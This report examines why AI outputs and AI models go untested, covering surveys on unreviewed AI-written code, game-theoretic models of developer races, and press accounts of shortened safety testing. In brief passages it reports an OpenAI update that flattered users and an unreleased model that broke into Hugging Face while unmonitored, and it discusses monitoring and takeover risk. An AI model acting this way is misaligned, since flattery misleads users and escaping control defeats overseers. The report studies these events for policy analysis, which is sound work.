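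Programmers seem to skip checks despite their doubts about AI-generated code. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and benefits if developers worry about unchecked code, surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 *State of Code Developer Survey*. AI had written 42% of the code they submitted. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, only 48% always verified it before submitting it. The survey suggests that effort is one reason, since 38% said AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's. The KPMG and McKinsey figures show how common unchecked work is, but not whether competition, effort or habit explains it.

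Records of what programmers did are more mixed. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, a pull request is a proposed change to a program that others can review before someone merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

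This partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the reviewers' comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 GitHub projects. In mid-2025, over half of the agent pull requests that these projects merged had received no human review. By February 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human work. The tenfold example would lead us to expect the opposite, so review does not always fall behind as AI output grows, at least over several months.

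The reviews were often thin, though. Averaged across projects, in 40% of cases the only person who looked at an agent's change was the one who had set the agent to work. Only 21.5% of human changes had no reviewer except their author. Projects seem to have used risk to decide which of the agents' changes to merge without review. They merged 69% of changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of bug fixes. Many public projects have nothing to sell, so competition for customers probably doesn't explain any of these patterns.

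Reviewers may also check AI code less carefully as they get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, the approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell. The paper attributes the reviewers' shift to habit and a growing workload, but some may instead have learned which agent changes they could safely trust. The paper argues against this by noting that the changes did not get smaller, but size is a weak measure of difficulty.

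In *Cognitive Debt*, Meng (2026) models the combined effects of habit and competition. People judge the risk of an AI failure from how often they have recently seen one, so their estimate falls with each period that passes without a failure. An estimate of 10% that drops by a fifth each time is about 5% after three such periods. Meanwhile, people rely more on AI, which makes a serious failure more likely. Workers also lose pay or standing if they produce less than average, so they have to keep up when everyone else uses more AI. After a failure, this pressure can lead them to patch the AI's mistakes with more AI. Meng does not test the model on data.

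Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* likewise reports the view of Catalini and colleagues that competitive pressure leads some companies to deploy AI before people have fully checked it. This argument is also theoretical. The surveys and field data above are consistent with it, but they fit an explanation based on cost and habit equally well.

In the programming contest, 8.6% of Claude's drafts and 28.4% of Codex's failed the hidden tests, which gives some idea of how much faulty code would get through without any review. A professional would reject more than that, because a program can pass its tests and still be insecure or hard to maintain. But the contest problems were harder than much everyday programming.

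Few failures have become public, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. The public ones include Deloitte's report with the invented court quotation and a report withdrawn by KPMG, which had helped run the survey on unchecked AI use. The consultancy EY retracted a cybersecurity report in which AI had made up 16 of the 27 citations, according to Leodex's *KPMG: 56% of AI users made costly mistakes from unverified outputs*, a brief and so far unconfirmed account. Looking up 27 citations takes a few hours at most, a small expense compared with the price of a consultancy report, so habit or carelessness seems to explain such cases better than the cost of verification. The evidence on software outages is weaker because Amazon disputes most of the link between its incidents and AI.

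### Whether automation shrinks the supply of reviewers

A shortage of reviewers would matter less if firms could train more of them. Catalini and colleagues fear that AI will make this harder, because people learn to judge work by first doing it themselves, and AI is taking over the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn. They call this the missing junior loop. In their model, experience changes each year by

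*m* + *x* − *d* × *S*,

where *m* is the time people spend doing the work, *x* is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date. Experience settles at (*m* + *x*) / *d*.

Suppose people spend 0.4 of their time on the work (*m*) and 0.1 on practice, and their experience fades by 10% a year. Experience then settles at 5. If AI takes over most of the work and *m* drops to 0.1, experience eventually falls to 2. Because the cost of a check is inversely proportional to experience, a check would then cost two and a half times as much at the same wage. The decline is slow, so after five years experience would still be about 3.8 and a check would cost about 30% more. Raising practice from 0.1 to 0.4 would prevent the decline.

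MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that people could use AI to get that practice faster, compressing years of work experience into months. Catalini and colleagues see a limit, because an AI can learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Practice with AI would therefore work best for the tasks where firms need people least.

In the equation, reviewing adds nothing to experience, but Agarwal and colleagues note that programmers have long used code review to train newcomers and share knowledge. Juniors who review AI work with a senior colleague might become good reviewers without writing much code themselves.

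The evidence for a shrinking supply of reviewers is mostly indirect. Murray, citing research that Catalini and colleagues draw on, reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. This suggests that fewer people are starting on the path to becoming reviewers. It cannot show that reviewers are already scarcer or less skilled, because new employees take years to become senior, and firms could still change how they train people.

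Existing experts may also lose their skills. In Meng's model, the most skilled people benefit most from AI, so they hand over more of their thinking to it and eventually become worse at working unaided than people who started with less skill. The closest evidence Meng cites is a field experiment with Boston Consulting Group analysts, in which heavy AI users did worse than a comparison group on problems beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows people relying on AI when they shouldn't, which could happen without any long-term loss of skill.

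Juniors may already have fewer chances to learn by reviewing code alongside others when the code comes from an AI. In the GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48% of human changes, while someone other than the person running the agent took part in reviewing only about 25% of agents' changes.

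## Racing to release first

Most of the firms in the earlier examples did not compete for customers. Competition gives a firm another reason to skip checks, because a rival can release its product while the firm is still testing and permanently win customers.

Researchers have modelled the trade-off between safety and speed for at least a decade. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build a powerful AI. A team that takes more precautions is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win. Han and colleagues (2020) examined when unsafe development spreads through a population of competing developers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is closer to ordinary testing. Its model includes firms that choose when to release a product, can test it first, and can withdraw it if it turns out to be unsafe.

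### The choice between releasing and testing

Two firms each have a new AI technology. A firm can release it untested in period 1, or spend period 1 on tests and release it in period 2 if they find nothing wrong. The model has six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* | Chance that a firm's technology is unsafe | 0.4 |
| *L* | Liability: what an unsafe release costs a firm that has the whole market | 2 |
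| *δ* | Weight of period 2 relative to period 1 | 1 |
| *ρ* | Correlation between the safety of the two technologies, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) | 0.8 |
| *k* | Market share that an early firm keeps when its rival follows in period 2 | 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9 |
| *β* | Chance that the test catches an unsafe technology | 1 |

Profits and losses are expressed as multiples of what a safe technology earns in one period when it has the whole market. If that is $100 million, an *L* of 2 means $200 million. The example's values are invented.

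Firms that release at the same time split the market equally, along with the profit or liability. An unsafe technology does its harm in the period of its release. Everyone then knows it is unsafe, and the firm withdraws it. If only one firm releases early and its technology is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market when the rival arrives, so its first-mover advantage is *k* − ½.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early firm might keep more than half the market. Its users produce data that improve the product, and they find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. A developer can also use its best model to build the next one faster. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. It would be small if rivals could get similar data elsewhere, or if extra data soon stopped helping.

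A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. But if the developer lets anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it cannot take back the copies.

In this model, the test itself is free, so a firm's only losses from testing are a period of sales and perhaps part of the market.

In this example, a firm with no rival would test before releasing. If it released at once, it would have a 60% chance of earning 1 in each period and a 40% chance of losing 2, for an average of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If it tested first, it would earn nothing in period 1 and 0.6 on average in period 2. It would still test first if the test were imperfect, as long as the test caught more than 75% of unsafe technologies.

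### When the test is perfect

With a perfect test (*β* = 1), two sums decide what competing firms do. One is the average profit from a single period on the market without testing:

*E*ₛ = (1 − *λ*) − *λL*.

In the example, this is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If it were positive, both firms would release immediately, and doing so would also maximize their combined earnings. Choi and colleagues therefore focus on cases where it is negative.

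The other sum is the value of getting ahead:

*E*ₚ = *δ*(1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*)(*k* − ½).

The product (1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*) is the chance that both technologies are safe, which is 55.2% here. A head start helps a firm only in that case, because if one of the technologies is unsafe, it is off the market in period 2 whatever happened earlier, and the other firm has no competitor.

If the rival waits, a firm that releases early changes its own profit by *E*ₛ + *E*ₚ. If the rival releases early too, the change is ½*E*ₛ + *E*ₚ, because the firms then split the market and each bears only half of the expected loss. Releasing early is therefore more attractive when the rival does it as well. There are three possible outcomes:

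| Value of getting ahead | What each firm does | Range of *k* in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *E*ₚ is less than half the size of *E*ₛ | Waits, whatever the rival does | Below 0.68 |
| *E*ₚ is between half and the full size of *E*ₛ | Does what it expects the rival to do | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| *E*ₚ is larger than the size of *E*ₛ | Releases early, whatever the rival does | Above 0.86 |

The next table gives the average profits of firms A and B over both periods.

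| | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.324, 0.324 | 0.324, 0.324 | 0.324, 0.324 |
| Only A releases early | 0.179, 0.269 | 0.290, 0.158 | 0.345, 0.103 |
| Only B releases early | 0.269, 0.179 | 0.158, 0.290 | 0.103, 0.345 |
| Both release early | 0.224, 0.224 | 0.224, 0.224 | 0.224, 0.224 |

These figures come from weighting A's profit in each outcome by its probability. If both firms wait, there is a 55.2% chance that both technologies pass the test and each firm gets half the market, and a 4.8% chance that only A's technology passes and A gets all of it. A's average profit is then 0.552 × 0.5 + 0.048 = 0.324. If only A releases early and *k* is 0.9, A loses 0.2 on average in period 1 and earns 0.552 × 0.9 + 0.048 = 0.545 in period 2, for a total of 0.345.

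When *k* is 0.6, the lead is too small to be worth the risk. A does better by waiting whether B waits (0.324 against 0.179) or releases (0.269 against 0.224). Both firms test, so competition does no harm.

When *k* is 0.8, the firms are in a stag hunt. A prefers to wait if B waits (a payoff of 0.324 against 0.290) but prefers to release if B releases (0.224 against 0.158). Both firms waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both releasing. A will wait only if it thinks B is at least 66% likely to wait too, so both firms can end up releasing early because each fears that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

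When *k* is 0.9, A earns more by releasing early whatever B does. If B waits, A earns 0.345 by releasing early and 0.324 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 0.224 by releasing early and only 0.103 by waiting. The same is true for B, so the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both release early and earn 0.224 each, although each would have earned 0.324 if both had waited to test.

The two firms together lose 0.2 from the race, but the public can lose far more. Suppose that an unsafe release does 10 units of harm in total, of which the firms bear 2, and that users gain as much from a safe technology as the firms do. Releasing one period earlier then brings an average benefit of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and an average harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The firms and the public together lose 2.8, which is fourteen times the firms' loss.

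The stag hunt also depends on the assumption that a firm with half the market does half the harm. This may be reasonable for errors that affect each customer separately, but it is less so for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because one malicious user may be enough to cause the harm. If each firm bore the full loss of 2 for an unsafe release, two firms that both released early would each lose 0.176 on average. With *k* at 0.9, a firm would then want to release early only if its rival waited, so one firm would release early and the other would test.

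### Why similar technologies make the race worse

In this model, when testing is perfect, similarity between the firms' technologies makes them less careful, even though if one product is unsafe, the other probably is too. Similarity also makes it more likely that both are safe, in which case the firms share the market in period 2 and a firm that entered first has the larger share.

If the technologies in the example were independent (*ρ* = 0), both would be safe 36% of the time instead of 55.2%. The value of a head start would fall from 0.221 to 0.144 when *k* is 0.9. This drop would turn the Prisoner's Dilemma back into a stag hunt. The dilemma returns once *ρ* rises above about 0.58.

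AI technologies may well be this similar, since many products build on the same few models. Choi and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data so that they can try other approaches. They also favour public support for models with open weights, which would make it harder for an early firm to keep its customers. But open weights could have a drawback in their theoretical model, because if more firms build on the same open AI model, their products will share more of its faults, so *ρ* may rise while *k* falls.

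### When firms wait for a rival to go first

Real tests miss some unsafe technologies, which gives a firm a reason to watch what happens to its rival. Suppose the test in the example catches only 75% of unsafe technologies. A firm whose technology passes can lower its estimate of the risk that it is unsafe from 40% to 14%. If the rival has already released a similar technology that proved safe, the estimate drops to 2%. If the rival's technology proved unsafe, the estimate rises to 65%, and the firm would do better to stay out of the market even though it passed its own test.

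A firm can get this information without taking the risk itself if its rival releases first. Choi and colleagues find that both firms may therefore hold back, even though they would earn more together if at least one released early. Suppose two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe (*ρ* = 1), with a 45% chance of being unsafe. The test catches 75% of unsafe technologies, *L* is 2, both periods count equally, and a firm that releases early keeps only 60% of the market.

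| | A's profit, B's profit |
|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.078, 0.078 |
| Only A releases early | −0.020, 0.220 |
| Only B releases early | 0.220, −0.020 |
| Both release early | 0.100, 0.100 |

If A releases early, it takes all the risk, while B learns for certain whether its own technology is safe and still gets 40% of the market. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn 0.078 each. They would have earned 0.100 each if both had released early. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the firms test more than is good for their profits.

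When firms release early less often than would be best for them, they may still be doing the right amount of testing for everyone else. If users again gain as much as the firms do from a safe technology, society does best when both firms wait, provided that an unsafe release does more than about 4.3 units of harm in total. The firms bear only 2 of those units. More generally, Choi and colleagues show that waiting is best for society when the possible harm is large enough and later profits do not count for much more than early ones.

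Better tests do not necessarily end a race. Suppose the chance of an unsafe technology is back at 40%, the two technologies are still identical in safety, and an early firm keeps 90% of the market. Both firms release early however good the test is, and each earns 0.2. With a test that catches 80% of unsafe technologies, each would have earned only 0.156 if both had waited, so they lose nothing by rushing. With a perfect test, each would have earned 0.3. The better test therefore creates a verification shortfall that did not exist before, because both firms would now earn more if they both waited, but they still release early.

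Whether firms race also depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues analyze the general case with *L* and *δ* both equal to 1, assuming that firms avoid races that arise only from fear of each other. If an early firm keeps 80% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when the chance of an unsafe technology is between 50% and about 62%. Between about 62% and 73%, firms may instead hold back more than is in their interest. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, which gives them the highest combined payoff. Whether the problem in each of the lower two ranges occurs depends on how good the test is and how similar the technologies are. Races occur at the lower risks because the advantage of a head start can then outweigh the expected loss from an early release.

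### How the number of firms changes the race

Choi and colleagues' model has only two firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study what happens as the number of firms grows. The firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

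Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

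A simpler example shows how this can happen. Each firm spends part of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its budget it spent on speed. The winner gains 1 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 1 if there is.

| Number of firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Average gain per firm |
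|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | −0.24 |

With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09 but stays in the race, because it would lose 0.27 on average if it dropped out and the others carried on as before. It would still face the 27% chance of catastrophe and could no longer win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that governments can increase the risk of catastrophe by limiting every AI firm's resources, for example by restricting access to computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also lower the risk, because each firm spends some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda therefore favours combining limits on the number of competitors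 with support for those that remain. Commitments to slow down, which matter for agreements between competitors, also play a role in the model.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competing firms. In its model, each firm chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which helps the firm win, but the firm with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A firm that is more careful than its loosest rival gets no extra safety, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In equilibrium all firms are equally lax, and the firm that most wants to win determines how lax they can be.

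In Polborn's model, a shared level of restriction can last only if loosening it is dangerous enough to deter that firm. The condition is

*α* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *v*/(1 + *v*/*N*) ≤ *ε*.

*N* is the number of firms, and *v* is the value of winning to the firm that values it most, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. *α* is higher when a small technical lead has more influence on who wins. On the right-hand side, *ε* is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when a firm loosens its restrictions by 1%. If *v* is 0.1 and *α* is 1, the left-hand side is 0.024 with two firms and 0.009 with ten. Ten firms can therefore keep tighter restrictions than two can, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins when there are more firms.

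This holds for any number of firms as long as the firm most eager to win values winning less than it fears a catastrophe. If *v* is above 1, going from two firms to three increases the pressure to loosen restrictions. If *α* is high enough, every firm loosens its restrictions as far as it can, even when the prize is small compared with the possible loss.

The two papers differ because a firm in the 2025 model can tighten its restrictions without spending anything, whereas safety in the 2026 model uses resources that could go to speed. The 2026 model seems closer to testing before release, which takes staff, computing power and time. But neither paper estimates its effects from data, so a competition authority cannot tell from them whether the next merger between AI developers would lead to more testing.

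### Prisoner's Dilemma or stag hunt?

People who want their own side to build advanced AI quickly often describe the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which would make restraint pointless. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes that description. The post is about whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), not how long to test an ordinary product.

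Two sides each choose whether to build an AI. If one side wins and keeps control of its AI, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. With probability *q*, the winner loses control and both sides lose *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, both get 0.

Suppose the rival does not build. A side that builds alone then gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average, which is worse than nothing if *q* is above

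*W*/(*W* + *D*).

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below this crossover and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The next table uses *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A builds | 0.5, −1.4 | −1.0, −2.6 |
| Only B builds | −1.4, 0.5 | −2.6, −1.0 |
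| Both build | −0.45, −0.45 | −1.8, −1.8 |

At 5%, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. At 20%, A would rather hold back if B does, but would still build if B builds, because building then gives A −1.8 and holding back gives it −2.6. A would hold back if it thought B was at least 44% likely to do so. An agreement could then work without punishments, but each side would need good evidence that the other was keeping to it.

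The post responds to commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. It notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. At 10%, the race is a stag hunt for anyone who thinks losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

That comparison is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody can measure *W* or *D*. A commenter on the post objected that the winner might value the prize at least as highly as it feared doom. For instance, a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might accept a large risk to get it soon. The crossover would then be 50% or higher, and Ash's figure would be about right. But the model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If the loser's could too, then at high enough risks each side would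 do best not to build, even if the other did.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, reached a similar result for countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

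(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.2, the left-hand side is 2.4. Both countries accelerate if *c* is 2, but if *c* is 3, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. Abraham and colleagues therefore do not claim that the race must be a Prisoner's Dilemma, despite the title of their paper.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe will not stop a race that has already begun. If the rival is going to deploy AGI anyway, a country faces the same catastrophe whether it races or not, so the harm, however large, does not affect its choice. The choice then depends only on the difference between winning and losing, which favours racing. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy AGI despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe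 gets worse.

The models contradict each other less than they seem to, because the same cancellation occurs in the other two when the rival races. In the LessWrong example, A does better by building if B builds, however large *D* is. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing, while Abraham and colleagues look at the choice before a race begins, when a country may still expect its rival to hold back. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what each side believes the other will do. AI companies' large investments give each company a reason to expect the others to race, which makes the better equilibrium of a stag hunt harder to reach even if it exists.

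Others doubt that racing benefits even the racer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate the prize, and that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, it is a mistake to treat a rival's choice as fixed when deciding whether to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also questions whether going fast is clearly in the racer's own interest.

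The cancellation matters less for the testing of ordinary AI products. A developer whose chatbot or coding agent fails pays some of the cost itself, and it can avoid that cost by testing first, whatever its rivals do. In Choi and colleagues' model, a higher liability can therefore stop a race that has already begun. If the test is perfect and an early firm keeps 90% of the market, a firm that joins its rival's early release earns an average profit of 0.224 when *L* is 2, but only 0.024 when *L* is 3. Waiting to test would still earn it 0.103, so it tests when *L* is 3.

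## Evidence that rivalry reduces testing

The models in the previous section show how competition could lead firms to test less. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare similar firms that face different amounts of competition, or the same firm before and after a rival appears. The public record on AI developers consists mostly of press reports, the companies' own accounts and their written policies, and it contains no clean comparison of either kind.

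### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Chivers, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Its sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). This is direct but anonymous testimony that rivalry was the motive.

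Some tests also became less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by training its models further on, for example, biological data to see how much they could help someone build a weapon, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes examined an unfinished version of a model instead of the one OpenAI released.

OpenAI replied that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

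Both explanations could be true, and the length of the tests cannot separate them. Suppose that the share of faults still undetected after *T* days of testing is

*e*^(−*T*/*τ*),

where a larger *τ* means slower tests. The firm stops when another day of delay would cost more than the faults it would find. In this invented example, *τ* is 60 days at first, and missing every fault would cost the firm as much as 600 days of delay.

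| | Best length of testing for the firm | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 138 days | 10% |
| Tests become ten times as fast | 28 days | 1% |
| Delay becomes six times as costly | 31 days | 60% |

Automation and competition both cut testing to about a month, but the firm misses far fewer faults with automation and far more with competition. The published reports give testing times but not the share of faults missed. In the Financial Times article, however, a GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would miss these unless automation had also sped up that kind of search, which suggests a loss of quality.

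### Late safety reports

Developers sometimes release a model before they publish the results of its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, in April. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report and said the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

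A late report doesn't prove that a firm skipped a test. Writing up results takes time from staff who could be preparing the next release, so a firm in a hurry might run every test and delay only the report. But until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the firm ran the tests.

### Failures with other explanations

One of OpenAI's best-known testing failures is weaker evidence that rivalry reduces testing. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had run its usual tests. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, the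 tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The account never mentions rivals. It describes a check that was unlikely to catch this fault, and managers who gave too little weight to a warning. Competition might still have played a part, since a company that fears losing users has more reason to trust users' ratings, but the account doesn't show this. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when the metrics look good.

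OpenAI also gave a different reason for a more serious failure in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Underestimating the risk leads to too little checking even in a firm with no rivals.

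Afterwards, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models above a certain capability use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. A rival that did without the monitoring could use that computing power for research, so monitoring is a competitive disadvantage, which OpenAI accepted only after the incident.

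The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

The developers' own policies are better evidence that rivals matter. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which are documents describing how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models. Most of the promises developers make in them are voluntary.

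OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates in its current form from April 2025, has a clause about competitors. It covers models with "High" capability, which would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability, which would create a new kind of threat. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area." It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it must meet three conditions:

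- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and it does limit how far a race could go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 50. OpenAI could then lower its own to 51. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not respond by going lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. But a single careless firm without the clause can lead all the others to lower their safeguards almost to its level.

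The clause would let OpenAI release a model with weaker safeguards after a worrying test result, but OpenAI would still have to measure what the model can do.

Whether this is reasonable depends on the danger. If criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, and relaxing them may do the public little harm. The argument for relaxing safeguards is much weaker when the danger is that a model itself acts against its developer's wishes, because a second badly controlled model adds its own risk whatever the first one does. The clause applies to both dangers, though its first condition should rule out many cases of the second danger.

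A rival can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the company's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the existing risk from other developers' models. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Other developers have written similar provisions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

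Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such a commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic promised instead to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan's statement is evidence that rivals' behaviour changed a safety commitment, but not that Anthropic tested any model less.

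OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause in the first big case under the framework. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, and required stronger safeguards. The clause's future is uncertain because OpenAI is rewriting the framework. When it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* later that month, the company was still working out how to put its new practices into a formal document.

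### Releases that developers held back

Developers have also delayed releases while facing strong competition. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company could not withdraw the weights once they were public. OpenAI released the model in August.

Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, giving up the chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic delayed the release partly because it worried about speeding up the race, not just to test Claude for longer. Still, the case shows that a firm can give up a head start and that a rival's release can end its restraint.

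Tests have affected releases as well. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, at what it called "great cost and delays".

These cases rule out the strongest version of the racing argument, that competition always outweighs caution. They can't show how much more the same firms would have tested without rivals. Outsiders also seldom hear about tests a company quietly dropped, though they do hear about delays it wants to announce.

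### A race between pairs of volunteers

An experiment can control what the public record can't. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of online volunteers played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in every round:

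| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

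The next table works out a player's average earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds, the expected length.

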